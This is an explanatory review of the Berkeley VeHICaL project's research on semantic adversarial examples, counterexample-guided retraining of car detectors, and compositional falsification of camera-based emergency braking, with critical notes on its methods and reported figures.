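# Semantic adversarial examples and counterexample-guided data augmentation in the VeHICaL project

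## How changing a scene differs from changing pixels

Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a machine-learning model get them wrong. In computer vision the alteration is usually tiny. For example, a researcher adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a stop sign. People still see a stop sign, but a neural network (a program that learns from labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows) classifies it as something else. Two papers with overlapping authors proposed looking for a different kind of failure. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) argued that tests should change things that have a meaning where the network is used, such as the position of a car or the light on a road, and should check whether a wrong answer endangers the whole machine. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) turned part of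 this into a procedure that renders road scenes, keeps the ones a car detector gets wrong, and retrains the detector with those pictures added. The first paper appeared at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV), the second at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The networks they tested are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

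Much of the work was part of VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems), a project funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and led by Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley. The award record, CPS-VO's *VeHICaL* (2018), gives the project's dates as September 2016 to August 2021, and TerraSwarm (2016) put the award at $4.6 million over five years. VeHICaL studied cars and drones that share control with a human operator, so testing vision networks was one of several strands. The IJCAI paper acknowledges the VeHICaL grant, number 1545126. So does *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* by Seshia, Jha and Dreossi, the revised version of the CAV paper that IEEE Design and Test published in 2020. The 2018 conference version, which has the same title, instead acknowledges a different NSF grant, two programmes of the defence research agency DARPA, and Berkeley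 Deep Drive. However, slides for the project's October 2018 annual meeting, by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *VeHICaL*, include both the IJCAI and CAV papers among its results.

### The pixel-level problem

Write x for a picture, stored as a long list of pixel values, and F(x) for the network's answer. A colour picture 1000 pixels wide and 600 high has three values per pixel, so x holds 1.8 million numbers. A pixel-level adversarial example is x + δ, where δ is a list of the same length holding the amount to add to each value. In their CAV paper, Dreossi and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimisation:

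minimise μ(δ) such that F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

Here μ measures the size of the change, for example as the largest change to any single value. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "yield" for a stop sign, replaces the condition with F(x + δ) = t, where t is the target label. The attacker can also add a mask that limits changes to a chosen part of the picture, such as the glasses on a face.

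The condition on F makes this problem hard to solve exactly, so attackers approximate. The fast gradient sign method does it in one step. Training a network relies on a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture shows, for each pixel value, whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and shifts every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

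δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x))

This attack adjusts the picture to raise the loss, which training lowers by adjusting the network. It fixes the size ε of the change δ in advance and tries to raise the loss as much as it can within that limit, rather than looking for the smallest δ that fools the network. A larger ε fools the network more often but is easier for a person to notice.

Neither formula includes a check that the altered picture still shows a stop sign. δ must therefore be so small that nobody can see the change, which guarantees that the old label is still right.

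### The scene-level problem

The semantic version starts from a description of the scene. Let M be the modification space, the set of all scene settings the search may choose from, with one dimension per feature. An image generator γ turns a point m in M into a picture γ(m). In the IJCAI paper, Dreossi and colleagues built a generator with fourteen dimensions that pasted cars onto road backgrounds, and they required every modification to have a meaning in the application. Because the generator places the car, it can also record the correct answer, which is the car's position and apparent size. The tester compares F(γ(m)) with that answer, and a mismatch is a counterexample.

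Changes to a scene don't need to be small, because even if a car moves across the whole road, its label moves with it. This seems to be the most fundamental difference between changing a scene and changing pixels, more so than the realism of the pictures.

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, stated the property that a good network should have. They call it semantic robustness: a small change to the scene must cause only a small change in the output. With the symbols above, it reads:

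for every m′ in M, if m′ ≈ m, then F(γ(m′)) ≈ F(γ(m))

One ≈ sign compares scenes and the other compares answers, where what counts as close depends on the application. For example, a detector's box around a car should stay where it is if someone repaints the car, and should move a little if the car moves a little. Jain and colleagues then pose the pixel-level problem for scenes, looking for the smallest scene change π such that F(γ(m + π)) ≠ F(γ(m)).

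The condition is weaker than correctness in one respect, because a network that misses the car in both scenes gives the same answer twice and passes. That network fails the IJCAI test, which compares each answer with the truth.

In an invented example, a dark car on a pale two-lane road covers 100 by 60 pixels of the 1000 by 600 picture. Its lateral position is measured from 0 at the left edge of the road to 1 at the right. Moving the car half a lane changes that coordinate from 0.50 to 0.75 and leaves every other setting alone. If this shifts the car by its own width in the picture, 6,000 pixels change from car to road and another 6,000 from road to car. Those 12,000 pixels contain 36,000 numbers, many of which change by more than 100 brightness levels out of 255. A fast gradient sign attack with ε set to 2 levels may change all 1.8 million numbers in the picture, but none by more than 2.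 A proof that the network withstands every change of up to 2 levels would therefore not cover the moved car. Testing every position and brightness setting would also miss the attack, because no such setting reproduces its faint pattern.

### How far apart are two scenes?

Semantic robustness depends on how closeness between scenes is defined, which is awkward because a scene's settings are of different kinds. Position is a length, brightness is a ratio, and a background is a name. The IJCAI paper offers one possible distance for its own generator, which adds the number of differences in background and car model to the Euclidean distance over the ten numerical settings. On the scale of the example, moving the car half a lane gives a distance of 0.25, while swapping it for a nearly identical model gives 1. A braking system would probably need a different weighting.

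In a footnote, Jain and colleagues doubt that a single function can capture distance in such a mixed space, and they add that the function should also approximate human perception. The addition in m + π is also a problem, because it is unclear what adding a small amount to "forest" or "rain" would mean. A claim that a network is robust to scene changes "up to size 0.5" is therefore hard to interpret. It is much easier to check robustness to changes in one feature at a time, with everything else fixed.

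In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dreossi, Ghosh, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia fit pixel-level and semantic tests into one scheme with three parts: a set of admissible inputs, a constraint on distance, and a target behaviour that counts as failure. For the group's own scene searches, they measure distance between counterexamples and look for ones that are far apart, because the aim is to collect varied failures. How far each counterexample is from an original picture does not matter in these searches.

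### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose someone puts a sticker on a stop sign and a network no longer recognises the sign. The change is physical and easy to describe, but it is a semantic modification only if the modification space has coordinates for properties such as the sticker's position, size and colour. An attacker who optimised the sticker's pattern pixel by pixel solved the pixel-level problem with the rest of the image masked, then printed the result. Many researchers draw the line elsewhere. *StyleAT* (2026), on defending face recognition, counts adversarial eyeglasses and hats as semantic attacks.

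A different difficulty arises when the tester darkens the scene until no person could find the car. The generator's label still places a car on the road, so a detector that reports an empty road has failed by the definition. The IJCAI generator checks that its cars are visible. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, formally requires that the label people are most likely to give be the same before and after the change. That condition excludes the darkened image, which is fair when comparing a network with human sight but less obviously right for a braking system, because the car is there whether or not anyone can see it. In that case, the remedy may be a different sensor rather than more training images.

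A network can also fail on an image that nobody has altered, such as a photograph of a lorry under a bridge at dusk. *NatADiff* (2025) calls such images "natural adversarial samples", though no adversary exists. The IJCAI procedure has no adversary in the everyday sense either, and in its simplest form it draws scenes at random. "Counterexample", a word from software verification, is a better name for its results. The procedure still doesn't cover photographs, because they come without coordinates that a tester could adjust before trying again.

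Papers from 2025 and 2026 use the term "semantic" more loosely, and often replace the hand-built image generator of the 2018 papers with a generative model. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) is the closest to the 2018 work. It starts from real driving images, finds the internal code from which an image-generating network can reproduce them, and searches nearby codes for shadows or road textures that cause errors in a map-building system. The road layout stays fixed, but the code has no dimension labelled "shadow" for a tester to set. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) applies the term to images generated from written instructions, with no original picture. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), "semantic" refers to the model's output. The attack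 is pixel-level by the 2018 definitions, because it uses imperceptible pixel changes to make an image-describing model report content the attacker chose.

### The case for testing scenes, and the security objection

The argument for semantic testing rests on three premises, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

Many misclassifications do no harm. In the CAV paper, Dreossi and colleagues illustrate this with two pictures that Inception-v3, an image classifier, got wrong. In one, the car ahead is too far away to be a hazard. In the other, it is close and slightly on the wrong side of the road, so missing it could lead to a violation of the safe distance. They use this distinction to confine the search to a region of uncertainty, the situations in which a perception error would decide whether the system stays safe. Taken alone, the distinction is a reason to analyse the whole system,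 but not a reason to change scenes rather than pixels, since a pixel-level attack on the image of the nearby car could be just as dangerous as an unlucky position.

The preference for changing scenes rests on the premise that meaningful changes are more likely in use. Jain and colleagues describe them as "more likely to occur in reality" and note that pixel-level manipulations are usually not realisable in the physical world. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* also calls perturbations that disregard context somewhat ad hoc. None of these papers measures how often either kind of change occurs. The premise is still plausible for perturbations like the fast gradient sign attack's. Cars change position all the time, but ordinary camera noise would hardly ever match a pattern that depends on one network's gradient at one picture.

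Testing effort is also limited. The CAV paper notes that a 1000 by 600 colour picture can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million forms, too many to search. A space of fourteen settings is far more manageable. In the 2020 version, Seshia and colleagues emphasize this limit for small embedded devices, where engineers lack the resources to harden a network against everything.

Together, the premises support testing scene changes before pixel changes. They do not show that pixel-level weaknesses are safe to leave alone. A security researcher will object that an attacker uses whatever perturbation works, whether or not it occurs in nature, and has every reason to choose one the testers skipped. The authors reply, in the CAV paper and again in 2020, that they are setting priorities and "not… ignoring arbitrary modifications", which they agree deserve attention for security reasons.

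How reasonable the reply is depends on what the attacker can alter. Someone at the roadside can only alter the scene, with paint, stickers or lamps, and a modification space could include those. Someone with access to the camera's data can alter any of its 1.8 million numbers. Attacks of this second kind still work. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, with full access to the model, changes of 4 levels out of 255 were enough to plant chosen content in its description of an image, and 1 level was enough for video. The introduction to the 2020 version also goes further than the reply, recommending that a network be made robust "to only those adversarial inputs" that are meaningful and matter to the system. That is sensible for accidents, but it would leave a gap against an attacker with access to the data.

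Another limit is that a modification space defines which scenes are possible but not how often they occur. Uniform random sampling, one of the methods in the IJCAI paper, gives every point in the space the same chance, so a sports car on a dim forest bridge may come up as often as a family car on a bright motorway. If a detector fails on 3 per cent of these sampled scenes, its failure rate on real roads could be far lower or far higher. To estimate that rate, a tester has to assume how often each setting occurs. Scenic, a scene-description language from the same group, later provided a way to write down such assumptions.

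## Finding a detector's failures and retraining on them

Testers cannot render every point in a modification space, so they need a way to choose which scenes to try. The Berkeley group first looked for failures without retraining anything. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) tested two car detectors on 1,000 rendered pictures of one Honda Civic at different positions on one countryside road. SqueezeDet was a small network designed for driving, and YOLO ("You Only Look Once") was a general-purpose detector. Plotting the results over the road revealed a blind spot for SqueezeDet towards the right in the middle of the road and one for YOLO on the far left. YOLO's boxes also became less accurate as the car moved away. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues say that a proper comparison would need many combinations of cars and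 roads.

The IJCAI paper of 2018 used a much larger modification space and added retraining.

### The loop, step by step

1. A sampler picks a point in the modification space.
2. The image generator renders that scene and records where each car is.
3. The detector draws a box around everything it takes to be a car.
4. The program compares these boxes with the true ones. If precision or recall is below 0.75, the picture is a counterexample.
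5. The program adds each counterexample to the augmentation set and writes its scene settings into the error table.
6. Once the augmentation set is large enough, the researchers retrain the detector on the original pictures plus the new ones, and start again with the retrained detector.

A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with a true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Because each picture contains one to three cars, missing even one lowers recall to 0.67 or less, which is below the threshold of 0.75 and makes the picture a counterexample. One false box also makes it a counterexample, unless the detector has found three real cars, in which case precision is exactly 0.75 and the picture passes.

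The generator's fourteen settings are the background, up to three car models, two position coordinates for each car, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. It had 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. For each background, a user marked the drivable road with a trapezoid and set how large a car should look at its near and far edges, and the generator calculated the sizes in between. With three cars, there are 35 × 36³, or about 1.6 million, combinations of background and car models, even without varying the cars' positions or the picture settings, so a search of 10,000 scenes leaves nearly all of them untried.

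### Four ways to choose scenes

Dreossi and colleagues compared four samplers. Uniform random sampling leaves gaps and clusters. Halton sampling fills the space more evenly. Along one dimension from 0 to 1, it can start with 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8, so that each new point lands in a gap left by earlier ones. Other dimensions are divided into thirds, fifths and so on instead of halves.

Cross-entropy sampling draws scenes from a probability distribution, shifts the distribution towards the scenes that worked best as counterexamples, and draws again. The fourth method is uniform sampling with the rule that counterexamples must be at least 0.5 apart. The group's distance formula counts a different background or car model as 1, so this rule only excludes near-repeats of the same cars on the same road.

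The 2017 tool also offered a more selective search. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the detector's score for unrendered scenes, and the search next tries the scene with the lowest plausible score. This saves rendering time if the predictions are accurate enough.

### What retraining gained

The main experiment used SqueezeDet, with 1,500 training pictures and 750 test pictures drawn at random from the generator. Average precision and recall on the test pictures both started at about 98 per cent. The researchers then used each sampler to collect 1,500 counterexamples, put half into the training set and kept the other half as a test set. A fifth test set mixed counterexamples from all four samplers. The published scores are averages over five runs.

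For comparison, they also retrained with ordinary augmentation, randomly cropping, mirroring or blurring half of the training pictures. The table gives the average change from the original detector's scores across the five counterexample test sets, in percentage points.

| Augmentation method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (crop, mirror, blur) | +4.91 | +4.46 |
| Uniform random counterexamples | +14.43 | +14.56 |
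| Halton counterexamples | +16.05 | +14.57 |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | +16.11 | +6.18 |
| Random counterexamples at least 0.5 apart | +14.95 | +14.26 |

Retraining on counterexamples from any sampler gave much higher precision than ordinary augmentation, and every sampler except cross-entropy also gave much higher recall. Cross-entropy sampling probably did less for recall because its 750 counterexamples were too similar, which gave the detector less to learn from. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes the group's later testing toolkit, recommends samplers that learn from results, as cross-entropy sampling does, for producing similar counterexamples, and samplers that ignore results for producing diverse ones. However, cross-entropy sampling did find the hardest scenes. The original detector's precision on them was only 37 per cent, and no retrained detector got above 62 per cent.

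The paper favours Halton sampling because it did well on both precision and recall. Its lead over random sampling is under two points on precision and almost nothing on recall, and the paper reports no spread for the five runs, so the difference may be noise. Encouragingly, the Halton-trained detector also beat the randomly trained one on the random test set, with 79 per cent precision against 76, so the gains do not seem to depend on training and testing with the same sampler.

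### Would any new pictures have helped?

The counterexample test sets contain only pictures on which the original detector failed. Its score on them is therefore low by construction, and nearly any other detector would do better, even one trained on the same 1,500 pictures from a different random start. Bowman (2021) makes the same point about language models in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. If a model makes any errors, someone can build a test set on which it scores zero, and readers can infer almost nothing about its ability from that zero. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered language tests against 18 models in turn. Scores generally fell for all the models they tested, but fell further for a model built on the same base as the filtering model.

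So the gains of 14 to 16 points over the original detector are inflated by an unknown amount. The comparison with ordinary augmentation is fairer, because nobody chose the test pictures to make either retrained detector fail. The selection should help both, so it would not easily explain a ten-point gap in precision between them.

That comparison has a different weakness. Cropping and blurring reuse the same cars on the same roads, while each counterexample is a new scene. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of adding new scenes from the effect of choosing scenes the detector had failed on. To separate them, the researchers would have needed another detector, retrained with 750 new scenes drawn at random, whether or not the original detector got them right. Failures probably help more, since a detector has little to learn from scenes it already handles, but how much more is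 unknown.

Training and test pictures also came from the same generator. This was deliberate, so that a difference between picture sources could not distort the results, and real photographs were left for later work. The experiment is evidence about pasted cars on 35 backgrounds, and showing any benefit on the road would require a separate test.

### Error tables

An error table has one row per counterexample and one column per feature. Some columns hold settings the sampler chose, such as brightness or position. Others hold descriptions a user supplied, such as "forest" or the direction a car is facing. The researchers used the table to explain failures and find more of them.

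For features without a natural order, they counted which combinations occurred most often. Of 500 counterexamples, 13 combined a forest road, one white car seen from behind and other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. This conclusion goes too far, because the combination made up under 3 per cent of the failures, and they did not report how often it appeared in pictures the detector got right.

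For numerical settings, they used principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction in which the counterexamples are most spread out. It has one value per setting, and a large value means the setting varies a lot among the counterexamples.

The paper interprets these values in two opposite ways. It first calls settings with large values "don't cares", meaning that the detector fails whatever the setting is, and says that the detector is sensitive to settings with small values. It then reports large values for the first car's lateral position (0.74), brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44), and concludes that the detector is not robust to changes in these three.

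The "don't care" interpretation makes more sense. If a detector fails only in dim scenes, brightness hardly varies among its failures and gets a small value. If brightness makes no difference, failures occur at every brightness level and the value is large. (A detector that fails in both very dim and very bright scenes would break this rule.) The analysis of a later experiment seems to return to this interpretation. Lateral position had the largest value, 0.77, yet the conclusion was that the detector was more sensitive to changes in the image than to where the cars were.

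The confusion may not have hurt the search, because varying the settings that make no difference, while keeping the others close to known failures, is a good way to produce more failures whichever name is used. The researchers also narrowed the search to the cars and backgrounds that recurred most, including a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a narrow forest bridge. In 10,000 tries, the guided search found 329 counterexamples, against 103 for uniform sampling, 96 for uniform sampling with the distance rule, and 287 for Halton sampling. The guided search therefore found about three times as many as uniform sampling, but only about 15 per cent more than Halton sampling, which used no table.

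These counts are hard to reconcile with other numbers in the same paper. Finding 103 failures in 10,000 random scenes implies a failure rate of about 1 per cent, but the original detector's recall on the 750 random test pictures implies a rate of about 6 per cent. Recall averaged 98.4 per cent across those pictures and 74 per cent on the randomly sampled counterexamples, and pictures that are not counterexamples have perfect recall. The timings don't fit either. Halton sampling found nearly three times as many failures per try as uniform sampling, yet the paper reports 92 seconds per counterexample for Halton and 30 for uniform, and explains the difference by the number of tries needed. I would not rank the samplers on these figures alone.

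The researchers then retrained SqueezeDet with only 250 pictures from the guided search. On the random test set it reached 75 per cent precision and 87 per cent recall, close to the 76 and 87 per cent of the detector retrained with 750 random counterexamples. They attribute the reduction in pictures to the error table, but their repeated-loop experiment suggests that a smaller set may be enough without the table.

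### Repeating the loop

In that experiment they used uniform sampling and ran several rounds, each time searching for failures of the best detector so far. They varied the number of counterexamples added from 8 to 50 per cent of the size of the original training set. In the first round, adding 17 per cent, or about 255 pictures, raised precision on unseen counterexamples from 70 to 82 per cent and recall from 80 to 92 per cent. Adding 50 per cent, or 750 pictures, raised them slightly less, to 80 and 91 per cent.

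The most persuasive result comes from the original 750 test pictures, which had not been selected to make any detector fail. The best third-round detector scored about 99.7 per cent on both measures there, up from about 98.4. The researchers had worried that training on failures would worsen performance on ordinary scenes, but it did not. The detectors improved less steadily on older failures. On the first round's counterexamples, precision reached 86 per cent in the second round but was only 84 per cent for the third-round detector that did best overall.

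Finding the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The researchers stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They call this growing difficulty "an informal, empirical measure of increasing assurance" in the network.

### Does a harder search mean a safer detector?

The claim has some merit if sampling is uniform. If each try takes the same time and the target number of failures is the same in each round, search time is inversely proportional to the failure rate. An increase from 6 hours to 26 would then mean that failures had become about four times rarer. The number of scenes tried would be a better measure than hours, which also depend on the computer and the code.

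Such a count can give an upper bound on the failure rate. If a detector fails on a share p of scenes, the chance that it handles n independent random scenes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5 per cent once p is larger than about 3/n, so after n scenes without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, use the exact formula, which requires about 1,500 tests without a failure to show 99.8 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence.

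Ten thousand scenes without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.03 per cent. Driving requires a much lower bound. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) puts the human rate at roughly one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. The rule would require 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident just to show that a car matches this rate.

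Like any failure rate measured on sampled scenes, the bound also covers only scenes drawn in the same way from the same generator, so it does not apply to a road that is not among the 35 backgrounds. It also does not apply directly to the other samplers, because Halton points are not independent draws and cross-entropy sampling keeps changing its distribution. The results of a long search with either mostly reflect how well that search works. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats a low estimated failure probability and good coverage of the space as separate reasons to stop testing.

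Retraining produces a new detector, so the count has to start again from zero. A tester who restarts after every failure and stops at the first long run without failures will be too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a more careful stopping rule for a system that stays fixed. The method bounds the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid however often the tester checks it. It still needs test cases that represent actual use, or a known way to correct for the difference.

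### Two older methods of the same kind

Researchers were retraining detectors on their mistakes long before 2018. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces the practice, called hard negative mining, to face detectors of the mid-1990s. Most regions of a photograph contain no face, so researchers trained on a small sample of background regions, ran the detector on more pictures, added its false alarms to the training set and trained again. With neural networks, they usually did this only once, and they had no proof that repeating it would converge.

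The IJCAI loop differs by rendering new scenes instead of searching a fixed collection, and by keeping each scene's settings. Dreossi and colleagues also distinguish their method from hard negative mining, which they say adds negative examples to reduce false alarms. That describes the 1990s version, but not the 2016 method in the paper they cite, by Shrivastava and colleagues. The 2016 method picks the regions with the highest loss during training, whether or not they contain an object, and adds no pictures. It would have been a stronger baseline than cropping and blurring.

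The loop is modeled on counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a way of writing programs automatically. A learner proposes a program, a checker looks for an input on which the program breaks its specification, and the learner tries again with that input added to its examples. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of query to the checker. A correctness query always returns a counterexample if the program is wrong, so an empty answer proves the program right. A counterexample query is weaker because it may return nothing even when the program is wrong. Sampling scenes can answer only counterexample queries, but the analogy holds because the paper's standard version of synthesis also uses them.

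The comparison with program synthesis fits less well on the learning side. A synthesiser must find a program that agrees with every example collected so far. If there are finitely many candidates, each counterexample rules out at least one, so the process must end. Retraining a network only reduces its average error, so the network can still fail on images it was retrained on. No similar argument shows that this loop will end.

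## When a perception error makes the whole system fail

The retraining loop treats every badly detected scene as a failure, even if the mistake wouldn't change how a car drives. A system-level counterexample is a scene in which the network's error makes the whole system break its safety requirement. To find one, a tester has to simulate the car as well as the network, because the outcome also depends on speed, distance and brakes.

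The main example in this work is automatic emergency braking. A neural network detects obstacles in camera images, a controller triggers the brakes, and the car's movement changes what the camera records next. A missed obstacle may therefore cause a crash, but the car may still stop in time if the network recognises the obstacle a moment later.

### Writing the requirement down

In the CAV paper, Dreossi and colleagues require the car to stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle at all times. They write this in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time:

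G[0,T] (‖p − q‖ ≥ 2)

Here p is the car's position, q is the obstacle's position, the double bars give the distance between them, and T is the end of the simulation. G stands for "globally", so the formula means that at every moment from 0 to T, the car is at least 2 metres from the obstacle. The operator F, for "eventually", requires something to happen at least once in the interval, such as the car stopping within ten seconds. Researchers still write driving requirements this way, for instance in the benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026).

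STL also gives each simulated run a score, called its robustness, that measures how far the run is from violating the requirement. For the braking formula, the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 2. A car whose smallest distance is 5 metres scores 3, and a car that stops 1 metre away scores −1. Falsification means searching simulations for a run that violates the requirement. The search program changes the starting conditions to lower the score until it falls below zero.

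### Splitting the search in two

A falsifier cannot also search through every possible camera picture. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, therefore search the car's speeds and distances separately from the pictures. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Replace the network with a stand-in that is always right, and find the starting conditions from which the car meets the requirement. Call this set U⁺.
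2. Replace it with a stand-in that is always wrong, and find the safe starting conditions again. Call this set U⁻.
3. Take the difference, U⁺ \ U⁻. This is the region of uncertainty, where the car is safe if perception is right and unsafe if it is wrong.
4. Render scenes that match this region, show them to the real network, and collect the ones it misclassifies.
5. Replay those scenes in the full simulation, with the real network in place. A run that breaks the requirement is a system-level counterexample. If there is none, update the region and search again.

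The saving comes from the first two steps, which need no pictures because the stand-in's answer is known in advance.

The numbers in this example are invented. A car brakes at 5 metres per second squared as soon as its camera or its radar detects a stationary van. The radar never fails but has a range of only 30 metres. The car needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

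| Starting speed and distance | Camera always right | Camera always wrong | In the region of uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 50 m | Stops 40 m short | Stops 20 m short | No |
| 20 m/s, 35 m | Hits the van | Hits the van | No |
| 20 m/s, 50 m | Stops 10 m short | Hits the van | Yes |

The tester needs pictures only for the run that starts at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from the van. Suppose the network misses the van at 50 metres in dim light. If it recognises the van at 45 metres, the car stops 5 metres short and the mistake is harmless. If it takes until 41 metres, the car stops 1 metre short and breaks the 2-metre requirement. The tester can distinguish these two cases only by running the replay.

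### What the search found

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia tried the method on a braking model built in Simulink, an engineering simulation program. The model used radar up to 30 metres and a camera with an image classifier beyond that. The car started at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle. The only requirement in this experiment was that the two not collide.

Dreossi and colleagues tested two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's distance, its lateral position and the brightness. AlexNet often missed cars in the middle of the road. When they replayed dim pictures of this kind, the simulated car crashed when it started at 25 miles per hour and 40 metres, at 27 miles per hour and 45 metres, and at 31 miles per hour and 56 metres. Other misclassifications were harmless. For example, when the simulated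 car started at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, it stopped with almost 10 metres to spare.

They also checked that the missed detection caused the crash by moving the obstacle to the side of the road, where AlexNet recognised it. At the same speed of 27 miles per hour and the same distance of 45 metres, the car stopped 9 metres short, which is good evidence. However, the paper lists only one picture for each run. A real camera would take many pictures on the approach, and the network would have to keep missing the obstacle until it was too late to stop.

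The Inception-v3 result is less clear. This classifier missed two cars in the CAV paper's pictures, and the closer one seemed to threaten the safety distance. The 2017 paper describes a replay of a close-range miss by Inception-v3, probably of that car. The obstacle was 4.88 metres away, well inside the radar's range, so the classifier's answer made no difference. At 4 miles per hour or more, the simulated car hit the obstacle even with perfect perception. By the method's definition, that scene is outside the region of uncertainty. The error could still be dangerous in a car that relied on its camera at short range.

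### What sampling can and cannot prove

A counterexample confirmed by the replay is a genuine failure of the simulated car, because the replay uses the real network. If the search finds nothing, the car may still be unsafe, because the tools estimate the safe sets from a sample of simulations. Dreossi and colleagues accept that one "cannot expect to prove system correctness" for models this complex.

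Sampling errors in step 2 are a particular problem because they can leave unsafe starts unsearched. If every sampled run in a patch happens to be safe with the always-wrong stand-in, the whole patch drops out of the region of uncertainty and is not searched for misclassified pictures. Samples can miss unsafe starts because these can lie close to safe ones. In the AlexNet test, a car starting at 24 miles per hour with 35 metres of room stopped in time, but one starting at 25 miles per hour with 40 metres crashed.

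The method also assumes that constant errors are the worst kind, which is reasonable if the only danger is hitting a stationary obstacle. But if another car follows close behind, braking suddenly for a distant obstacle can also cause a crash. A network that is wrong only at certain moments could then do more harm than one that is always wrong, and a region computed from the two extremes might miss the situations where it does.

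A proof would require a verifier that can show both simplified systems are safe, and a systematic way to cover the whole region of uncertainty. Related proofs now exist for small braking systems. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) divided the starting speeds and distances into 10,000 cells and replaced the camera with a network that generates images of 32 by 32 pixels. In the greyscale version, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464, using about 1,040 hours of GPU time. In the colour version, they have settled just over 80 per cent of the cells.

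These proofs cover every image the generator can produce under the chosen conditions. However, Akinwande and colleagues point out that there is no formal guarantee that the generator matches the camera it replaces. Compositional falsification has the same gap between rendered and real images, and it also leaves most of the images it could render untested.

### Retraining did not stop the crash

The CAV paper includes a small test in a driving simulator from the online-course company Udacity. The car followed a fixed route and braked when a neural network detected a cow on the road. Dreossi and colleagues trained this eight-layer network on 800 of 1,000 generated images and kept the other 200 for validation. The network reached 95 per cent accuracy, but they still found scenes in which the car hit the cow by changing the cow's position, orientation and colour.

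They then added misclassified images to the training set and retrained the network, once with the usual cross-entropy loss and once with a hinge loss. Both versions reached about 92 per cent validation accuracy. In a scene chosen to cause failure, the car still hit the cow with either version, but at a lower speed because it detected the cow and braked earlier.

Reducing impact speed matters even when the car still crashes, although the paper gives no speeds. In the invented example above, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that starts braking 30 metres from the van hits it at 10 metres per second. If the car starts braking at 35 metres, it hits the van at about 7 metres per second, with half the energy. Both cases violate the 2-metre requirement, so a pass-or-fail test would miss this improvement.

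In the 2020 version, Seshia and colleagues use the test to ask whether augmentation can "completely eliminate counterexamples" at the system level, and conclude that retraining with some counterexamples may not be enough. This is fair, but the test is weak evidence about retraining in general, because the augmentation set was probably tiny. They say the added images were the ones the network got wrong in the original test set. If that set was the 200 validation images, 95 per cent accuracy would leave only about ten images to add.

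The reported accuracies on the counterexamples suggest there were nine. The values 0.11, 0.00, 0.67, 0.89 and 0.77 match 1, 0, 6, 8 and 7 correct answers out of nine, with 7/9 truncated to 0.77 instead of rounded to 0.78. Nine images would add about 1 per cent to the training set, whereas the smallest addition in the IJCAI paper's repeated-loop experiment was 8 per cent. The images came from a test set, not from recorded crashes, so they may not have included anything like the scene in which the car crashed.

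A later study of an aircraft taxiing network had more success. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes retraining the network on images from runs in which the aircraft failed, mixed with images from safe runs so that it would not forget what it had learned. The retrained controller failed significantly less often. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that repeated repair from counterexamples ends for some restricted problems but can continue forever in a more general setting.

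### Did the hinge loss help?

The CAV paper also tests whether a different loss could make the cow detector more reliable. The idea was to ignore mildly wrong answers during training and concentrate on confident mistakes. For each image, the hinge loss is

max(0, k + highest confidence in a wrong answer − confidence in the right answer)

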